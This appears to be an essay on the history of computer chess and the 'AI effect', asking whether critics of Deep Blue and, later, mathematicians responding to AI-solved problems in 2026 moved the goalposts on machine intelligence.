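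McCarthy argued that a person would solve the problem quite differently. The person would decide to go around the pawns, then notice that Black's king couldn't interfere because it had to stay near a white pawn that was threatening to become a queen. The capture takes at most ten moves. If White's king started farther away and needed 14 moves, the problem would be no harder for a person, but a program would have to look eight plies deeper. The programs had found the right answer without the strategy that made the position interesting to Berliner.

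Ensmenger blames tournaments for this neglect of human methods. They brought ratings, publicity and prizes, including the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, offered from 1980 for the first program to beat a world champion. The publicity was especially useful in the late 1970s, when governments were cutting funding for AI research. But tournaments rewarded winning regardless of method, and the programs that won used minimax. Nearly all the chess knowledge in a minimax program was in its evaluation function, and the rest ran mechanically, so programmers could make the program much stronger without learning anything about how people think.

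Wilkins blamed chess itself more, because he considered it small enough for brute force to dominate. The history of selective programs supports him, since Slate and Atkin gave up selection after years of trying to make it work and would have had reason to do so even without a prize. McCarthy's proposed remedy suggests that tournament rules mattered too. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, which would have made careful selection more valuable.

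Ensmenger concluded that computer chess produced little theory, which is truer of theory about human thought than of theory about computing. Wilkins lists several ideas from chess that had spread to other parts of AI, including iterative deepening and exhaustive endgame databases. These ideas were useful, but they are not the core of human intellect.

### What people concluded from the matches

The best-known change of mind was Douglas Hofstadter's. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996 he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realized that it didn't. He added that Kasparov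 might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

Ensmenger presents this remark as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but the article he cites is from 1996, when Deep Blue lost. Hofstadter had therefore changed his view of chess at least a year before a machine won a match against the champion.

*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, was also written after Kasparov's victory. Davis said that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's 1979 guess, but he still thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploiting them, which the machine could not do. Davis foresaw that a later machine might win anyway, and held that a reasoner who can abstract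 would still be far more adaptable. After Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, he could no longer use the match result as evidence for this.

IBM had its own reasons to play down the machine's intelligence. Its website for the match, reproduced in McCarty's message, said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. IBM explained that earlier programs had tried to copy human thinking and weren't very good at it, so Deep Blue relied on computing power and a "simpler search and evaluation function". However, its designers later described a complex evaluation function.

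In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, disputed IBM's answer. He noted that IBM equated artificial intelligence with simulating human thought, which was only one part of the field. He argued that alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function, which came out of AI research in the 1950s, deserved the name as much as any technique. He suspected that IBM wanted to avoid the label because it had a bad reputation, which came partly from AI researchers repeatedly promising a chess champion within ten years. IBM was willing to compare Deep Blue to an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, although expert systems had begun as a branch of AI.

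Korf was right about where the methods came from. But by his definition, a program can be a great success in AI and reveal nothing about human intellect, so his defense of Deep Blue did not support Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim that a chess machine would reach the core of human intellect.

McCarthy (1997) made his most quoted criticism a month after the match, in *AI as Sport*, a book review for *Science*. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought Deep Blue's need for many millions of times as much computing as a human player showed how little people understood intelligence.

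McCarthy named three human methods that the champion programs lacked. People select which moves to examine. They also reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this too, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. And people divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but existing programs could not search it deeply.

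McCarthy believed that a strong Go program would have to divide the board in this way. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board. Its networks had learned to judge the whole board. McCarthy was therefore wrong that programmers would have to work out this human method before a machine could succeed at Go, but he described the chess programs of 1997 accurately.

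The philosopher John Searle went further than McCarthy and denied that the result mattered at all. In remarks that McCarty quotes, he called chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He considered a machine that beat people at it no more important than a pocket calculator. But a calculator gets exact answers, while Deep Blue had to rely mostly on estimates, because knowing that a best move exists isn't enough to find it.

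Kasparov came to think more highly of the machine as he played it. He had described chess, when speaking of Deep Thought, as a chance to compare brute force with human abilities. Then, in the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain to make a quiet bishop move. During the match, he found it so hard to believe a computer had chosen the move that he suggested people might have helped. He later said the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*).

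Schaeffer and his colleague Aske Plaat found nothing mysterious in it. At first, Deep Blue scored a queen move that won material highest. That score fell as the machine kept searching, because Kasparov would get good play in return. After about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, it found that the bishop move kept the gain without giving him that play. All of this was within the depth of its search.

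### McDermott's defense of blind search

Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, thought that most people who denied Deep Blue's intelligence were giving a bad reason. They said that it searched millions of positions "blindly" and understood none of them. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) replies that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into parts that are not intelligent, just as single neurons don't understand chess. Otherwise, the explanation would leave some intelligence unexplained.

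McDermott asks readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right position occurs to him, and people call this insight. If a computer did the same thing, people could see it laboriously checking all 10,000 positions and would call it blind. McDermott concludes that if the two processes give essentially the same results, and the grandmaster's results are intelligent, then the computer's are too.

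Kasparov's reaction to the bishop move fits this argument well. He saw only the move and took it as a sign that the machine sensed danger, while Schaeffer and Plaat could explain it by a falling score and a longer search. McDermott is right that working by mechanical steps doesn't prove a machine lacks intelligence, but it doesn't prove the machine has it either, since a pocket calculator works the same way.

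McDermott was less convincing when he challenged people to say how they knew that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, and he rightly objected that people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. But McCarthy had already suggested a test that doesn't rely on players' awareness. If people solved Berliner's position by a vast unconscious search, they should find it harder as the king's walk gets longer. McCarthy expected that they wouldn't. He didn't test this on players, but a psychologist could, and could test his prediction about the wide board the same way.

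McDermott doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does, but his argument requires only similar results, so it depends largely on which results count. Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equal in ordinary games of chess. Davis, however, pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was, though any beginner can.

McDermott didn't dispute limits of this kind. He wrote that Deep Blue couldn't recognize a chess piece or talk about a game it had just won, and that intelligence seemed to consist mainly of breadth. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about one very narrow subject. To him, saying that it didn't think about chess was like saying that an airplane doesn't fly because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue that the machine had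 avoided thinking. They disagreed about what to call Deep Blue's skill, but neither believed that its builders had reached the core of human intellect.

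## Was this a case of moving the goalposts?

Claude Shannon foresaw something close to Hofstadter's reaction 46 years before it happened. One of Shannon's four reasons for starting with chess was that people generally believed skillful play required thinking. If a machine could play well, he wrote in 1950, people would have to admit that machines might think or else "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The word "further" implies that they had narrowed it before. Shannon didn't mention that people might instead keep their concept of thinking and decide they had been wrong about chess, which is what Hofstadter said he had done. Anyone who accuses Hofstadter of moving the goalposts has to show that he narrowed his concept of thinking.

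### Early descriptions of the AI effect

Alan Turing had described the psychology behind such reactions in a 1948 report, quoted in Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). Turing thought that whether people call something intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. They have little temptation to call it intelligent if they can explain and predict its behavior. Two people can therefore disagree about the same machine because one has worked out its rules. Gonçalves links this passage to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

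Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, took a similar view in a 1961 survey of the field. He wrote that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than a collection of performances that people respect but don't understand. Feigenbaum and Feldman reprinted the survey in the same anthology as the chess paper.

The best-known slogan comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's version could simply mean that researchers stop calling solved problems "AI". Tesler's own version is a more serious accusation because it is about intelligence itself.

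Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think* that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". She also noticed that other fields absorbed the successful programs, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

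Sometimes a skill loses standing simply because machines make it easy. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) makes this argument about arithmetic. Once people could calculate quickly and accurately with a machine, they had less reason to value perfect arithmetic in one another, and it became less common in intelligence tests. This explanation doesn't fit chess as well. Calculators replaced mental arithmetic in shops and offices, but hardly anyone needed a chess move for practical purposes, and people still admire grandmasters.

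Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber clearly state the charge of moving the goalposts in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). They write that people commonly used arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as indicators of human intelligence, but stopped because machines now outperform people at them. If that is the whole explanation, the indicators counted only while machines failed at them, so no machine could ever have passed.

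In their next paragraph, however, Schaul and colleagues give another reason to lose interest in chess. Researchers used to argue that serious progress on the game would necessarily produce many insights, along with techniques for solving real-world problems, but Schaul and colleagues say it did not. People may therefore have dropped chess because machines had succeeded at it, or because the success had taught them little.

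### Three conditions for moving the goalposts

Suppose a teacher uses a vocabulary test to find good readers. One pupil has memorized a dictionary and gets full marks, but can't say what happened in a short story she gives him. She has good reason to drop the test, because she checked the ability it was supposed to measure and found it missing. She would have moved the goalposts if she had dropped it without asking him to read anything, just because she didn't want him to pass.

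To move the goalposts on machine intelligence, a person must have set or accepted a standard and then dropped it only because a machine met it as stated.

Newell, Shaw and Simon did set a standard. Whether Deep Blue met it depends on their exception for a machine that wins by means as different from a human's as a wheel is from a leg. But they didn't drop the standard because Deep Blue had won. Shaw and Newell died before it won, in 1991 and 1992. Simon had given chess a smaller role by 1973, when no program played anywhere near the world champion's level, and he later gave Deep Blue more credit than most people did, which is nearly the opposite of the AI effect.

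### Is the wheel exception an excuse?

The best defense of Newell, Shaw and Simon is that they published the exception nearly 39 years before Deep Blue won. If Simon had first thought of it in 1997, it would have looked like an excuse.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote down their exception early, but it may still have been too vague. They didn't say how far a machine's methods had to differ from a person's before the machine counted as a wheel. If Turing and Minsky were right, almost any method will seem less like thought once somebody has explained it. A determined skeptic could call every future champion a wheel, so that no machine could meet the standard.

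By 1970 Newell and Simon had already named minimax as a possible "wheel", a very effective method unlike a human's, and had ruled out very rapid arithmetic. Calling Deep Blue's enormous search a wheel in 1997 therefore didn't require a new rule. But the machine also relied on human chess knowledge, and even Simon didn't treat it as purely a wheel.

AlphaZero is harder to classify. It concentrates on promising moves, as people do, but it examines more than 14 million positions in three minutes. The 1958 paper gives no way to weigh these two facts against each other.

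Researchers could make the exception testable by agreeing on measurements and passing marks before anyone builds the machine. One obvious measurement is the number of positions a machine examines per move. By the 1958 estimate, people examine fewer than a hundred, and a limit of a hundred would exclude both Deep Blue and AlphaZero. But a limit on search would not be enough, because it would allow the grandmaster-level network by Ruoss and colleagues, which doesn't search at all during a game.

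A better test would also compare which problems are hard for people and which are hard for machines, as McCarthy did with Berliner's position and the very wide board. Psychologists could measure how human players do on many such problems, then decide how closely a machine's results have to match theirs. A machine that met this standard would count as humanlike, and skeptics couldn't dismiss it merely because they understood how it worked.

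Schaul and colleagues propose testing breadth instead. They start from a measure of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up a machine's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

score = sum of 2^(−K) × V over all environments

Here V is the total reward the machine can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. A machine that can only play chess scores in just one of infinitely many environments. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of 2^(−1000), so even perfect play would add almost nothing to the machine's score.

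Nobody can calculate this score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues suggest sampling many games instead and giving the machine a fixed amount of time for each, which it can divide between practice and scored play. Deep Blue would fail such a test, and nobody would have to examine its methods to show this. But a machine that works very differently from a human mind might pass, so the test is more useful to people who care about general ability than to Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wanted to learn how people think.

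### Hofstadter, AI researchers and the critics

Hofstadter came closest to moving the goalposts. In 1979 he expected a champion program to have general intelligence, but by 1996 he no longer believed that chess required thought.

But anyone could check Hofstadter's 1979 guess. Deep Blue's 1997 win disproved it by showing that a machine could become champion without general intelligence. Hofstadter was like the teacher who asks the pupil to read a story. He also openly admitted he had been wrong, whereas someone who moves the goalposts usually pretends they were always in the new place.

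AI researchers as a group never agreed on a standard. McCarthy, Donskoy and Schaeffer were complaining about computer chess by 1989, eight years before Deep Blue won the match. That timing helps their case but doesn't settle it, because programs were already beating grandmasters, and critics could have changed their standard because they expected machines to meet it. However, these researchers complained that programmers were learning little about intelligence, and they could support this with the work the field had produced.

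An apparent change of mind may also be a change in who is speaking. If one researcher calls chess the height of intellect in 1958 and another dismisses it in 1997, neither has moved the goalposts. Schaul and colleagues write that "consensus opinions change over time", which can happen because a new generation has replaced the old one. To show that researchers as a group moved the goalposts, someone would have to compare what the same people believed before and after the machines won.

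Some critics never accepted chess as a test. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy to start with chess until he argued with the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi in the second half of 1949. They thought chess unimpressive because it followed fixed rules, and wanted a machine that had mastered human language. Gonçalves says Turing designed his conversation test partly to meet their demand. Jefferson and Polanyi can't have moved the goalposts, because they rejected chess before any computer had played a game. Searle can't have moved them either, because he had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program can do.

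But critics can be unfair without moving a standard. Dreyfus made fun of a program that lost to a ten-year-old. Anyone who treats a machine's defeats as evidence against it should also treat its victories as evidence in its favor. If, as Ensmenger argues, Dreyfus's own loss to Mac Hack had nothing to do with his larger argument, then the ten-year-old's win was irrelevant to it too.

The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger for language than for chess, because critics such as Jefferson and Polanyi had asked for machines that could use language. Gonçalves holds that language models can now pass the Turing test, and he partly blames the AI effect for the complaint that passing it teaches us nothing about AI. He asks who would have said, before machines succeeded, that learning and using language takes no intelligence. But Jefferson died in 1961 and Polanyi in 1976, so they are not the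 people belittling the achievement today.

### Experiments on what people consider human

The wider public is the hardest to judge, because most people never wrote down what they thought a chess machine would prove. At Stanford, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran experiments on a related question, whether people who feel threatened by AI change their idea of what it means to be human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment.

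Santoro and Monin first listed 20 human attributes. They considered ten, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, to be shared with AI. They considered the other ten, such as having beliefs, feeling love and being moral, to be distinctive to people. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

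In the main experiment, about 800 other people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. Five studies with 5,111 participants in total included checks on whether people were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one of them, a brief mention of AI's progress produced the same result.

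Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this didn't happen. People considered logic as central to human nature as before. Santoro and Monin call their finding "the AI effect", but McCorduck was describing people who stop giving credit for a skill once a machine has it. The participants in these experiments rated the shared attributes as highly as before and the distinctively human ones more highly.

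The experiments therefore give only limited support to the charge. They do suggest that news about AI can change what people value in themselves, and logic did become less important relative to love and beliefs. But participants rated what is essential to being human, not what shows intelligence, and they did so soon after reading a single article. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the psychologists add that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who use such models every day might react differently.

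### The mathematicians' declaration of 2026

Mathematicians had a similar argument in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. According to *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), the problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize.

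The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they write, solving a famous problem was a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. They worry that AI will produce answers too fast for anyone to do this work, and that companies rush to announce results without citing the earlier research behind them.

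Mathematicians had said that understanding was their goal long before machines could solve such problems. William Thurston, another Fields medalist, wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. But not all mathematicians ranked it first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls an essay he published about 25 years earlier, which described a range of attitudes: some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priority. Gowers, also a Fields medalist, was reluctant to suggest that the problem solvers had the wrong attitude.

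The way mathematicians reward one another also favors solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that departments count papers and judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

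Doğan's criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that the signatories moved the goalposts. When only people could solve famous problems, whoever solved one had almost always understood something new, so a prize for the solution also rewarded understanding. A machine can now produce a solution before any person understands it. The signatories don't say that the problems were easy or that the machine failed to solve them.

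Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes closer to saying that the problems were easy, although he welcomes the results. In the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, he writes that some celebrated problems may prove not to be especially difficult in the age of AI. If machines with enough computing power can solve what seemed to require exceptional human ingenuity, he would count that as a discovery. Hofstadter had drawn much the same conclusion about chess.

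Newell, Shaw and Simon would have recognized what happened to Gowers's group in Cambridge, which tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main motivations for its work. Gowers still thinks the human process is worth understanding.

A mathematical wheel, meaning a machine that does mathematics by unhuman methods, could be more useful to mathematicians than Deep Blue was to psychologists. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to learn about human thought, which such a machine may not reveal. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and they can learn from a proof however a machine found it. Nguyen adds that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that the human proof classifying the finite simple groups is too long for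 any one person to absorb.

The signatories would be moving the goalposts if they rejected a machine's proof for being hard to absorb but accepted human proofs that were just as hard. They would also be moving them if machines began to explain their proofs well enough to teach mathematicians new ideas, and the signatories then decided that understanding had not been the goal.
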